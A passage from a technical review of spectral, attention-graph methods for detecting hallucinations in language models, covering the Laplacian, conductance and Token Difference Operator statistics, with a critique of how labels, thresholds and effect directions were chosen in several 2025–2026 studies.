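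Cheeger's inequality, in the form given earlier, applies to this normalised matrix. The appendix to *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* states a version for the ordinary Laplacian, with the weight of a cut divided by the number of tokens on its smaller side. It gives the upper limit for that ratio as √(2λ₂), but the general limit is √(2 d_max λ₂), where d_max is the highest degree in the graph. The omission matters for attention maps because a start marker that receives 80% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens has a degree of about 400. A small Fiedler value is then much weaker evidence of a bottleneck.

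### One graph per layer

LapEigvals treats each head separately, while Noël combines the heads of a layer into one graph before computing the Laplacian. Noël's 2025 paper allows any nonnegative head weights that sum to 1, and the two later papers weight each head by its total attention. Each row of an attention map sums to 1, so every head's total is T and the weighted average is a plain average. *Geometry of Reason* lists equal weights as a robustness check, but for ordinary attention this check repeats the original calculation.

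Averaging reduces the number of graphs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 1,024 to 32, but it can also hide what individual heads do. In the separated map, token 3 attends to token 1 and token 4 to token 2. If a second head swaps the two targets, each head's graph has two disconnected pieces and a Fiedler value of 0, but their average is the mixed map, with a value of 0.4. That value is defensible for the layer as a whole, which does connect all four tokens, but a detector that uses the average to look for failures in particular heads would miss both bottlenecks.

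### Hidden states as signals on the graph

Noël's other statistics come from graph signal processing, which studies numbers attached to the nodes of a graph. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) explains that the eigenvectors of an undirected graph's Laplacian act like waves. Eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues vary more rapidly across strong links.

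In this setting the hidden states supply the numbers. Let X be the matrix whose rows x_i are the hidden states of the tokens at one layer, and let u_m be the Laplacian's eigenvectors, ordered from the smallest eigenvalue to the largest. The energy in mode m is s_m = ‖u_mᵀX‖², and p_m is its share of the total. The statistics are:

| Statistic | Formula | Uses hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| **Fiedler value** | λ₂ | no |
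| **Dirichlet energy** | E = Σ_{i<j} w_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖² | yes |
| **Smoothness** | 1 − E / (λ_T ‖X‖²) | yes |
| **High-frequency energy ratio** | sum of p_m over the upper half of the modes | yes |
| **Spectral entropy** | −Σ p_m log p_m | yes |

Here ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X, and λ_T is the largest eigenvalue. Smoothness is close to 1 when strongly linked tokens have similar hidden states. The 2025 paper instead uses a smoothness index, E/‖X‖², which is not divided by λ_T and, unlike the later measure, is low for smooth signals.

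The line of four nodes from the first section, with a middle link of 0.1, shows how these statistics behave. Its Fiedler value is 0.095 whatever numbers the nodes carry. With one number per node, the other statistics are:

| Numbers on the nodes | Energy | Smoothness | High-frequency ratio | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 8.4 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.017 |
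| 4, 2, 4, 2 | 8.4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The first signal changes only across the weak link and the second changes across every link, so they are at opposite ends of the smoothness scale. But their entropy is the same, because entropy measures how widely the energy is spread, regardless of which modes hold it. The third signal is the second with 3 added to every node. This leaves the differences between nodes unchanged but raises smoothness from almost 0 to 0.90. A component shared by all of a model's hidden states would have the same effect.

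*Geometry of Reason* defines only the Fiedler value from attention alone, although it describes its method as operating on attention structure rather than hidden states. The high-frequency ratio, smoothness and entropy also depend on the hidden states, so they can change while the attention map stays fixed. A detection result obtained with them therefore cannot be attributed to the attention graph without a separate test of the hidden states.

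These statistics also take more computation than LapEigvals. A full eigendecomposition takes on the order of T³ operations per layer, and an iterative method such as Lanczos takes about T²k for k eigenvalues. Lanczos suits the Fiedler value and smoothness, which each need only one eigenvalue from an end of the spectrum. It saves less on the high-frequency ratio, which needs half the modes, and little on entropy, which needs all of them. The 2025 paper reports 10 to 60 seconds for texts of up to 512 tokens. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* reports that Lanczos adds 10 to 50 milliseconds for tool calls of under 200 tokens.

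### The query-key graph and its conductance

Averaging an attention map with its transpose merges each token's two roles: attending through its query and receiving attention through its key. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) keeps the roles apart by giving each token a query node and a key node, for 2T nodes in total. An undirected edge with weight a_ij links the query node of token i to the key node of token j, and there are no other edges.

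The degree of every query node is 1, and the degree of a key node is the column total c_j, the total attention its token receives. Normalising by both degrees gives the matrix M with entries

M_ij = a_ij / √c_j

The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of M describe how strongly it stretches vectors. Each singular value σ has unit vectors u and v for which Mv = σu and Mᵀu = σv. The graph's normalised adjacency matrix multiplies the combined vector, with u on the query nodes and v on the key nodes, by σ. If the sign of v is reversed, the matrix multiplies the combined vector by −σ instead. The normalised Laplacian is the identity minus this matrix, so its eigenvalues are 1 − σ and 1 + σ for every singular value. The largest singular value is always 1, which gives the trivial eigenvalue 0, so the spectral gap is 1 − σ₂.

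Conductance, written φ, is the Cheeger constant of this graph, the lowest ratio of cut weight to the smaller side's total degree. Cheeger's inequality becomes

φ²/2 ≤ 1 − σ₂ ≤ 2φ

For P, the best division puts the query of token 4 with the keys of tokens 2, 3 and 4. The cut has weight 0.6 and the smaller side has total degree 2.4, so φ is 0.25. The singular value σ₂ is 0.724, so the gap 1 − σ₂ is 0.276, which lies between the limits φ²/2 = 0.031 and 2φ = 0.5. For Q, φ is 0.294 and σ₂ is 0.570.

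Computing φ exactly is NP-hard, so it is impractical for real maps. Dahlem and colleagues instead estimate φ by ordering the nodes by their entries in the second pair of singular vectors, cutting the order at each possible place and keeping the lowest ratio. This estimate can be far from φ in the worst case, but they found that it was within a factor of two of φ on randomised comparison maps.

They interpret low conductance as a bottleneck and high conductance as attention spread too thinly. To show what healthy-looking patterns produce, they calculate the ratio for cuts that separate the first t tokens from the rest. When every token attends equally to all available tokens, the ratio is at least

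u / (2 + u), where u = 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/T

and it never falls below 1/5. When every token attends only to the w most recent tokens, the ratio is at most w divided by the number of tokens on the smaller side. A window of 50 in a text of 1,000 tokens gives at most 0.1 for a cut in the middle.

Low conductance is therefore normal for a head that handles local context. The share of heads with such a cut below 1/5 was 18% to 19% in GPT-2, 45% to 63% in Pythia-160M and 80% to 82% in the decoder of Flan-T5. These differences suggest that a fixed threshold would distinguish architectures more readily than it would detect errors. Dahlem and colleagues accept that conductance has no universal direction and must be calibrated on labelled answers.

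### What a spectrum cannot tell about direction

Their main theorem shows that any score computed from the singular values of M is the same for M and Mᵀ, because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values. In the query-key graph, transposing M only swaps the labels "query" and "key", which doesn't change the spectrum. The theorem also covers the eigenvalues of ½(M + Mᵀ), since that average is the same for both matrices.

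Their example has two tokens:

| | M | Mᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In M the second token attends to the first, and in Mᵀ the first attends to the second. Both matrices have the singular values 1 and 0. The example illustrates the algebra, but neither matrix can come from an actual attention map, because each has a row of zeros.

The theorem matters most for models such as BERT, in which tokens can attend both backwards and forwards. In a decoder, which writes text token by token, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The transpose of a decoder's attention map would have tokens attending forwards, so a decoder can't produce it unless every token attends only to itself. Averaging a decoder's map with its transpose preserves all the information, because doubling the entries below the diagonal and deleting those above it recovers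 the original. Information is lost later, when a detector replaces the matrix with its eigenvalues.

Dahlem and colleagues propose a second statistic for what symmetric measures leave out, the asymmetry coefficient

G = ‖½(M − Mᵀ)‖ / ‖M‖

where ‖·‖² is again the sum of squared entries; in software they add a tiny constant to the denominator. Reversing M does not change G either, so it measures the amount of asymmetry and not its direction. For a causal map the formula simplifies to G² = ½(1 − δ), where δ is the diagonal's share of the squared entries of M. In a decoder, then, G is a measure of self-attention. It is 0 when every token attends only to itself, and it is 0.520 for P and 0.511 for Q.

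### Whether the theorem covers LapEigvals

Dahlem and colleagues list LapEigvals among the detectors that cannot register direction. They describe it in their table of methods as using the Laplacian of a symmetrised graph, although they give the formula correctly as D − A in their discussion of related work. Binkowski and colleagues never symmetrise the attention map, so the classification needs checking against the matrix they use.

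One version of the claim is true but trivial. Every square matrix has the same eigenvalues as its transpose, so transposing the finished directed Laplacian changes nothing. The relevant test is to reverse the attention first and then apply the whole method. After P is transposed, its columns are the old rows. Column i sums to 1 and has i nonzero entries, so the new degree is 1/i and the eigenvalue is 1/i − a_ii:

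| Token | Eigenvalue from P | Eigenvalue from transposed P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 |

The values differ because the degrees in LapEigvals count attention received but not attention given, so the theorem does not cover LapEigvals. The matrix M passes the same test because its formula divides by both row and column totals. Transposing A and recomputing both sets of degrees gives Mᵀ, which has the same singular values as M. AttentionScore also belongs in the class, since transposing A leaves its diagonal unchanged.

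This does not make LapEigvals a useful detector of direction, because the test compares P with a map that no decoder can produce, and telling those two apart cannot help to classify answers. The real limitation of LapEigvals is that, unlike M, it cannot separate P from Q, and the transpose theorem does not address that.

A second objection in the same paper, that the trace of D (the sum of its entries) grows with the length of the text, also needs qualifying. Dahlem and colleagues' objection applies to plain column totals, which always add up to T, but LapEigvals uses column averages. The sum of these averages cannot exceed 1 + ½ + … + 1/T, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 tokens, and under equal attention it stays below 1.65 at any length. Individual eigenvalues can still depend on length through their positions, so averaging reduces the dependence on length but does not remove it.

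### The Token Difference Operator

Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of Attention*, instead ask how much of the variation between tokens remains after one attention step. A head multiplies its value vectors by A, and the singular values of A measure how strongly it stretches vectors. Attention sinks distort these singular values, so they don't reliably measure how much variation remains.

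Suppose again that every token attends only to the first. If the first token has the value 1 and the others have 0, the head copies the 1 to all T tokens, so a vector of length 1 becomes one of length √T. For 1,000 tokens, the largest singular value is 31.6 and all the others are 0. The output is the same at every position, even though the largest singular value is so high. The effect is already strong in P, whose first column contributes 2.14 to the sum of its squared singular values, which is 2.56. Viganò and colleagues prove that the largest singular value of an attention map is at least 1 and equals 1 only if all the columns also sum to 1, which is impossible for a causal map with any attention between tokens.

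Their correction measures length differently before and after the attention step. Before the step, each token has weight μ_j = c_j/T, its share of all the attention in the map, so a vector f has squared length Σ μ_j f_j². After the step, every token has weight 1/T, so the image Af has squared length (1/T) Σ (Af)_i². In the pure sink, the first token has an input weight of 1, and the vector that previously grew to length √T now has length 1 both before and after the step.

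The same holds in general. Each output (Af)_i is a weighted average of the inputs, and the square of an average is never greater than the average of the squares:

(Af)_i² ≤ Σ_j a_ij f_j²

Averaging both sides over all T rows turns the right-hand side into Σ μ_j f_j², so no vector can get longer. A vector with the same value on every token keeps its length.

The Token Difference Operator collects these stretching factors in one matrix. With C the diagonal matrix of column totals, it is

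C⁻¹AᵀA

after the factors of T cancel. Its eigenvalues are the squared stretching factors, all between 0 and 1. The first is always 1 and belongs to the constant vector, which carries no information about differences between tokens. The second, λ₂, is the largest share of squared variation around the weighted mean that can survive the step.

This also splits a head's output into two parts. Every token receives m, the average of the value vectors weighted by μ, plus a part that depends on its own row of attention weights. The squared size of the second part is at most λ₂ times the squared variation in the value vectors, measured with the two sets of weights. A head can therefore have a strong sink and still deliver different content to different tokens.

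Viganò and colleagues summarise the spectrum with the participation ratio, (Σλ_k)² / (T Σλ_k²), which is high when many eigenvalues have similar sizes. A centred version leaves out the first eigenvalue and replaces T with T − 1. The uncentred ratio can be computed without an eigendecomposition, from the trace of the operator and the sum of squared entries of a symmetric version of it. Forming the matrix product by the usual method still takes on the order of T³ operations. For a probe that uses the eigenvalues themselves, they kept only the 16 largest per head because computing the full spectrum was computationally demanding.

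They tested the correction on the heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B with 200 inputs. Several existing measures, including the log-determinant and the participation ratio of ordinary singular values, had correlations between 0.5 and 1 with the sink score. The corrected spectrum depended much less on the sink score and tracked the diversity of the head's output more closely. An entropy computed from the directed Laplacian's diagonal depended on the sink score least, which they attribute to its division by degree. But it missed part of the range of output diversity, so independence from sinks is not enough to make a measure informative about routing.

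### The same spectrum read in two ways

The Token Difference Operator and the query-key matrix are closely related. From the definition of M,

MᵀM = C^(−1/2) AᵀA C^(−1/2)

which has the same eigenvalues as C⁻¹AᵀA. The operator's eigenvalues are therefore the squares of Dahlem and colleagues' singular values, and λ₂ = σ₂². Four cases show what this means, with the pure sink taken as a limit:

| Head | Conductance φ | σ₂ | λ₂ of the operator | Centred participation ratio |
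|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token attends only to itself | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P | 0.25 | 0.724 | 0.525 | 0.43 |
| Q | 0.294 | 0.570 | 0.324 | 0.65 |
| Every token attends only to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dahlem and colleagues treat a σ₂ close to 1 as a sign of poor transport, because the graph has a bottleneck, whereas Viganò and colleagues treat a large λ₂ as a sign that the head can preserve differences between tokens. Both descriptions are mathematically sound. In a graph without bottlenecks, the position of a random walk soon stops depending on where it started, which helps mix information but makes it harder to deliver different information to different tokens.

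A pure sink concentrates attention as much as possible, yet it has the highest possible conductance, which Dahlem and colleagues associate with diffuse attention. Low conductance requires groups of tokens that attend to different places, so concentrating attention on a single shared token does not produce it. The bottleneck conjecture behind LapEigvals does not determine whether high or low conductance should indicate a wrong answer.

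Even after choosing a matrix, researchers must decide which summary of its eigenvalues to use, because different summaries can rank P and Q differently. P has the higher λ₂ because it preserves one pattern of variation strongly. Q has the higher participation ratio because it preserves two patterns moderately, with operator eigenvalues of 0.324 and 0.206 after the first.

| Matrix | What its spectrum retains | What its spectrum discards | Cost for T tokens |
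|---|---|---|---|
| **Directed Laplacian**, D − A | average attention received minus self-attention, for each token | which tokens attend to which | about T² additions |
| **Symmetrised Laplacian**, D − ½(A + Aᵀ) | how strongly groups of tokens are linked | direction; individual self-attention weights | T³ for all eigenvalues, T²k for k |
| **Normalised symmetrised Laplacian** | strength of links relative to the tokens' degrees | direction; overall scale of the links | as above |
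| **Raw map**, singular values of A | how strongly the head stretches its input, with sinks amplified | direction; positions of the attended tokens | T³ for all singular values |
| **Query-key matrix M**, or Token Difference Operator | how differently tokens distribute their attention, with sinks discounted | direction; positions of the attended tokens | T³ for the full spectrum or the participation ratio |

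## Scoring answers without a trained classifier

To score answers without training a classifier, a researcher still has to choose a statistic, the layers and heads to compute it from, and whether high or low values indicate hallucination. A detector that flags answers also needs a threshold. Labelled answers can guide each of these choices.

### How labels enter

The detector in *Geometry of Reason* compares one statistic at one layer with a threshold. Noël describes the threshold as the classifier's only parameter, but uses a small labelled set to choose the statistic, the layer and which side of the threshold to call wrong, as well as the threshold itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, 5 statistics and 32 layers give 160 candidates, each with two possible directions. Searching these with labels amounts to training a very small classifier, since a decision tree with a single split also learns its input,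 its threshold and which side to call wrong from labelled data.

Even a classifier this small can overfit. Suppose that 160 independent statistics carry no information and a researcher tests them on 50 answers, half of them hallucinated. The AUROC of each would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)) = 0.08

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers. The best of the 160, pointed in its better direction, would typically reach about 0.74. With 454 answers it would reach only about 0.58. Real statistics overlap, so the search has fewer independent chances to succeed by luck. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the high-frequency energy ratio and spectral entropy have a correlation of −0.975.

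Averaging over all layers and heads avoids having to choose a layer, but the researcher must still decide how to average. Dahlem and colleagues estimated the conductance of every head in Pythia-160M on HaluEval, a benchmark with both correct and hallucinated answers. The mean of the highest quarter of the conductances had a length-controlled AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.617 for the mean of the lowest quarter.

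The choice of direction, meaning whether a high or a low score indicates hallucination, is the easiest to overlook because a researcher can make it after seeing the result. Dahlem and colleagues report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, and state that this measures whether a statistic carries a signal, not whether a label-free detector exists. Taking the larger value also raises the average for a useless score above 0.5. With equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers, that average is 0.57 on 50 answers and 0.53 on 300.

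The choice of direction also affects comparisons between scores, which are fair only if the same rule for reversing applies to every score. *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a baseline that samples several outputs and measures their agreement. Its AUROC on Gemma 4 2B was 0.180 under the usual assumption that agreement indicates correctness. Noël and colleagues reversed the score and reported 0.820. In an earlier study of tool calls, Noël did not reverse a perplexity baseline that scored 0.27 and 0.28 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and concluded that it could not discriminate. If reversed, it would have scored 0.73 and 0.72.

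Accuracy, precision and recall also depend on a threshold. A researcher can set one without labels by flagging a fixed share of answers, such as the highest-scoring 5%, but this assumes a hallucination rate. Another way is to measure how far an answer lies from a set of answers known to be correct, but this still requires labelled answers, even though they all have the same label.

### True and false statements

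Noël's 2025 paper uses such a reference set. The detector takes the Fiedler value f of the final layer's symmetrised Laplacian and computes

z = (f − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for factual statements. It flags a statement when z exceeds a threshold, which Noël optimised separately for each subject domain. On 50 factual and 30 hallucinated statements, it classified 71 of 80 correctly, or 88.75%. Perplexity classified 60 correctly, and calling every statement factual would have given 50.

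With so few statements, the 95% interval for the detector's accuracy runs from about 80% to 94%. That interval assumes the thresholds were fixed in advance, but Noël doesn't describe a separate set of statements for tuning them. The detector also uses the labels twice, to select the factual reference statements and to set the thresholds.

In the paper's other experiments, the rule held for only some models. In three GPT-2 models, false statements had slightly higher final-layer Fiedler values than true ones, which is why the detector flags high values. In Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, false statements had lower values. The mean in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.80 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones, so a detector that flags high values would miss most of the false statements there.

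### Valid and invalid proofs

*Geometry of Reason* (Noël, ICML 2026) tests whether mathematical proofs are valid, and success at this does not establish success at detecting factual errors. Noël ran 454 proofs of competition problems through seven models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The proofs were in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. People wrote the 154 valid proofs, and a language model wrote the 300 labelled invalid.

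Noël reports effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' means divided by their pooled standard deviation. The best statistic for each model had an absolute d between 2.09 and 3.30. For two normal distributions with the same spread, this range corresponds to AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.99. Picking the best of 160 useless statistics could not produce effects this large on 454 proofs.

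Accuracy fell, however, when Noël separated the choice of detector from its evaluation:

| Model | Threshold tuned on all proofs | Held-out test set | Nested cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | 95.6% | 78.0% | 83.9% |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 94.9% | 83.5% | 82.8% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 94.1% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| **Phi-3.5-mini** | 93.4% | 75.8% | 84.8% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 85.9% | 73.6% | 83.9% |

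Nested cross-validation repeats the choice of statistic, layer and threshold inside each training portion, then tests that choice on proofs not used to make it. It gives the better estimate here because the held-out test sets contain only about 91 proofs. Noël attributes the drop to calibration rather than overfitting because the classifier has one parameter. But the procedure also chooses the statistic and layer, so overfitting could plausibly explain part of the drop.

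The labels are a larger problem. Noël inspected proofs that Lean had rejected but the score classified as valid, and relabelled 33 to 51 of them for each model. Some corrections are clearly right. For example, Lean had rejected a correct one-line proof that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11 because the check ran out of time. But the corrected data contain 205 valid proofs for Llama-3.2-1B and only 187 for Qwen2.5-7B, even though a proof's validity cannot depend on which model processes it.

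Relabelling only the proofs where the score and label disagree also favours the score, because each correction turns an error into a success. For Llama-3.1-8B, Noël relabelled 39 proofs, or 8.6% of the total. If the final threshold puts all 39 on the valid side, its accuracy under the original labels is 85.5% instead of 94.1%. In a neutral check, someone who did not know the scores would have reviewed every rejected proof.

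Authorship is also a confound, because people wrote all the originally valid proofs and a model wrote all the others. Noël therefore compared 16 valid and 16 invalid proofs that were all written by models. Three simple attention statistics fell from a d of 1.36 to 1.76 on the mixed data to below 0.2. The Fiedler value still had a d of 1.30, but the other spectral statistics did not reach significance. Lean had rejected the 16 valid proofs, and Noël had reclassified them as valid. If Noël found them through their spectral scores, like the other relabelled proofs, they were partly selected for the difference that the comparison is meant to test.

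A cleaner experiment started from valid human proofs and corrupted 40 of them by deleting steps or substituting wrong lemmas. In the final layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the high-frequency energy ratio rose from 0.331 to 0.378 (Cohen's d = 1.10, or an AUROC of about 0.78). This effect is well below the headline effects, but it is better evidence that the ratio depends on a proof's content, although deleting steps also shortens the proof.

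### Ablations and sliding-window attention

The choice of symmetric Laplacian made little difference to the proof results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best d was 3.00 with the ordinary Laplacian, 2.88 with the normalised one and 2.81 with a random-walk version. Using a single head per layer lowered the best d to 2.54.

In another ablation, Noël reports a d of 3.00 when weighting heads by their total attention and 2.91 when weighting them equally, although the two weightings are identical for ordinary attention. The published formula also confines smoothness to the range from 0 to 1, but invalid proofs average 1.005 at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and −0.144 at layer 22 of Phi-3.5-mini. The software apparently computes something other than the stated formulas, so the published thresholds can't be relied on in an implementation of those formulas.

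Noël also tried to connect the spectral statistics to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. Setting these heads' queries to zero in Llama-3.1-8B raised the Fiedler value in layers 4 to 10. A higher Fiedler value means better connectivity, and the paper elsewhere lists it as a mark of valid proofs, but Noël interprets this rise as a loss of connectivity.

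A simpler explanation is that zeroing a head's queries tends to raise the layer's Fiedler value, whatever the head contributed to reasoning. With zero queries, the head gives every token the same score, so it attends equally to all available tokens. The symmetrised Laplacian of the resulting attention map has a Fiedler value of exactly 0.5, the upper limit for long texts.

The most useful statistic also varied between models. The high-frequency energy ratio worked best for the larger Llama models, but in Mistral-7B smoothness at layer 26 did better, with a d of 2.09 against 1.87 for the best high-frequency ratio. Noël attributes the difference to Mistral's sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. But typical proofs had fewer than 1,000 tokens, so their attention mask was the same as in full attention.

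Two further results count against the sliding-window explanation. Smoothness was also the best statistic for Phi-3.5-mini, which Noël lists as using full attention, and nested cross-validation most often chose the high-frequency ratio for Mistral. Training with a sliding window could still have changed Mistral's weights, but this experiment cannot separate that effect from the other differences between the models. It does show that a statistic chosen on one model may not be the best for another. Thresholds transferred even less well, with those from Llama-3.1-8B giving 49% to 52% accuracy on three other models.

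The effect was much weaker on informal mathematics. Noël tested Llama-3.2-1B on 227 worked solutions in ordinary language, of which 53 were valid. The best statistic was the Fiedler value at layer 14, with a d of 0.78. It classified 77.1% of the solutions correctly, only one solution more than calling every solution invalid (76.6%). On a balanced subset of 98 solutions, its accuracy was 68.4%. Noël calls this "zero-shot", although the statistic and layer differ from those used for the Lean proofs.

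### Faulty tool calls

Noël's February 2026 study of tool calls is closer to practical use. A tool call is a structured request from a model to other software, with a function name and arguments, and a hallucinated call can run before anyone notices the mistake. Noël applied the same four spectral statistics to 1,000 calls per model and domain. In the best-known result, smoothness at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B detected 213 of 217 hallucinated calls, a recall of 98.2%.

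The precision behind that figure was 23.6%. The number of flagged calls follows from the recall and precision:

| Model, domain and statistics | Hallucinated calls | Recall | Precision | Calls flagged | Correct calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, general, smoothness at one layer | 217 | 98.2% | 23.6% | about 903 | 88% |
| **Mistral-7B**, general, entropy at one layer | 207 | 94.7% | 22.0% | about 891 | 88% |
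| **Qwen2.5-0.5B**, general, smoothness at one layer | 200 | 78.0% | 40.0% | 390 | 29% |
| **Mistral-7B**, general, five statistics | 207 | 82.1% | 60.5% | about 281 | 14% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, finance, three statistics | 613 | 86.1% | 81.0% | about 652 | 32% |

The Llama detector in the first row is less accurate than Noël's description of it as near-perfect suggests, because it flags nine calls in ten. Flagging the same number at random would catch about 196 of the 217 hallucinations, and the detector catches only 17 more. It has some use for clearing calls, since about 4% of the roughly 97 calls it passes are hallucinated, compared with 21.7% overall.

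The balanced setting in the last row comes from financial tool calls, 61.3% of which were hallucinated, so flagging every call would already give a precision of 61.3%. With the same recall and false alarm rate, precision would drop to about 43% at the general domain's hallucination rate of 21.7%. The five-statistic detector for Mistral is stronger evidence, with an AUROC of 0.900. It catches 82.1% of hallucinations while flagging only 14% of correct calls.

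Noël used labels to choose both the configuration and the threshold for these results. The configuration came from a search for the combinations of layers and statistics with the highest recall or the highest AUROC. Four statistics at 32 layers give 128 candidates and about 265 million possible sets of five, so even a partial search has many chances to fit noise. Noël set the thresholds by a grid search on 50 to 100 validation calls. The paper recommends labelling the same number for every new deployment, because thresholds do not carry over to another model or a substantially different set of tools. The claim that the method needs no labelled training data is therefore true only if "training" excludes this calibration.

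### Reversals of direction

In the proof study, Noël writes that the direction of each effect is consistent across architectures. The reported means contradict this, both between studies and between nearby layers of the same model:

| Statistic | Model and layer | Material | Mean when correct | Mean when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fiedler value** | GPT-2, final | statements | 0.77 | 0.81 |
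| **Fiedler value** | Llama-3.2-1B, final | statements | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| **Spectral entropy** | Llama-3.2-1B, final | statements | 1.51 | 1.67 |
| **Spectral entropy** | Llama-3.2-1B, final | proofs | 3.01 | 2.55 |
| **Spectral entropy** | Llama-3.2-3B, layer 25 | proofs | 1.82 | 2.45 |
| **Spectral entropy** | Llama-3.2-3B, layer 27 | proofs | 3.03 | 2.44 |

A rule such as "hallucinations have high entropy" therefore has no fixed meaning unless it specifies the model, layer and type of text. The two entropy results for Llama-3.2-3B come from layers only two apart, so averaging across layers could cancel much of the signal.

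Dahlem and colleagues found that, with the same model and statistic, hallucinated answers tended to have low conductance on HaluEval but high conductance on MedHallu, a medical benchmark. They passed supplied answers through each model and averaged the estimated conductance over all its heads. Across models, 47.5% of the hallucinations on HaluEval fell in the third of answers with the lowest conductance, while 45.1% of those on MedHallu fell in the third with the highest. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, hallucinations were spread about evenly across the thirds.

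They attribute the reversal to two kinds of failure, with bottlenecks more common on HaluEval and thinly spread attention more common on MedHallu. The benchmark labels do not record which failure occurred, so the result is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it.

Answer length may also explain why the direction differs between datasets. Hallucinated answers are usually longer than correct ones on HaluEval but slightly shorter on MedHallu. If conductance falls as answers lengthen, as it can in heads that attend only to nearby tokens, length alone would give hallucinated answers lower conductance on HaluEval and higher conductance on MedHallu. Some signal remained after Dahlem and colleagues controlled for length, but its direction was the same across length groups in only 7 of 12 model-dataset pairs.

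Assuming the wrong direction for a feature can make a detector perform much worse. For Pythia-160M, the difference in conductance between hallucinated and correct answers had a d of −2.6 on HaluEval and +0.3 on MedHallu. Under the normal approximation, a detector that flags low conductance would have an AUROC of 0.97 on HaluEval and 0.42 on MedHallu. Someone who developed the detector on HaluEval would have good reason to trust it, but it would do worse than chance on MedHallu.

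Collecting more unlabelled answers from a new domain shows how conductance is distributed there, but not whether hallucinations tend to have high or low conductance. Swapping the labels "correct" and "hallucinated" would leave the unlabelled data unchanged. Flagging both ends of the distribution would avoid the choice, but it would also flag the end where correct answers are more common. The score can be computed without labels, but using it to detect hallucinations in a new domain requires either labelled answers or the assumption that hallucinations fall at the same end as in the old domain.

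### Calibrating with few labels

Dahlem and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 labelled examples are enough to set a threshold and determine whether high or low scores indicate hallucination. Whether that is enough to determine the direction depends on the strength of the signal. With 50 labels, half of them hallucinations, the estimated direction would be wrong less than once in 200 attempts for a score with a true AUROC of 0.70. At a true AUROC of 0.58, which corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.3, it would be wrong about one time in six, and with 100 labels about one time in twelve. Errors are more frequent when hallucinations are rare, because a random sample of 50 answers contains only two or three hallucinations at a rate of 5%.

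These calculations assume that the researcher has already chosen the statistic and the layer. If the researcher also uses the same 50 labels to choose among 160 candidates, even a useless statistic can reach 0.74, as the earlier example showed. Distinguishing a weak score from chance therefore requires more labels or fewer candidates.

Published methods differ in how much they leave to the labels:

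| What labels decide | Example |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | AttentionScore averaged over all heads and layers, with its direction fixed in advance and answers only ranked |
| **Direction** | Dahlem and colleagues' AUROCs for conductance |
| **Reference answers and thresholds** | Noël's 2025 detector |
| **Statistic, layer, direction and threshold** | Noël's detectors for proofs and tool calls |
| **Weights on many statistics** | probes, including LapEigvals |

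Noël and colleagues tested several of these levels on tool calls, which they labelled by checking each call against a reference. The best single spectral statistic had an AUROC of 0.773 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.767 for Llama-3.2-3B. They describe this detector as training-free, but they used labels to set its threshold by Youden's J (recall minus the false-alarm rate). A combination that used labels only for calibration reached 0.72 to 0.81 across models.

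Logistic regression on summaries of how five statistics change across layers reached 0.856 and 0.896 on the same two Llama models. Gradient-boosted decision trees given every statistic at every layer reached 0.918 and 0.957. Each split in a tree thresholds one statistic at one layer, as the detector in *Geometry of Reason* does, and the trees combine hundreds of these splits.

These classifiers were trained on several hundred labelled calls, whereas calibration needs only 50 to 100. LapEigvals gives its classifier thousands of inputs for each answer, far more than these classifiers receive.

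## Training a probe on Laplacian eigenvalues

LapEigvals trains a single probe on directed Laplacian eigenvalues from every attention head in a model. Binkowski and colleagues first described it in February 2025 and presented it that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The February version tests it on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

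### The procedure

To repeat the main experiment:

1. Ask the model every question in a dataset with the same prompt, and save its answers. The main prompt requests a brief answer and gives five solved examples.
2. Give a judge model each question, its reference answers and the model's answer. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, marks the answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. Discard the refusals and label the incorrect answers as hallucinations.
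3. Put 80% of the answers in a training set and 20% in a test set, with the same share of hallucinations in both.
4. For each head, compute one eigenvalue per token of the prompt and answer: the average attention the token receives minus the attention it gives itself.
5. Sort each head's eigenvalues and keep the k largest.
6. Join these lists in a fixed order of layers and heads, so that each answer has one long vector.
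7. Reduce each vector to 512 numbers by principal component analysis.
8. Fit a class-balanced logistic regression to the training answers and compute its AUROC on the test answers.

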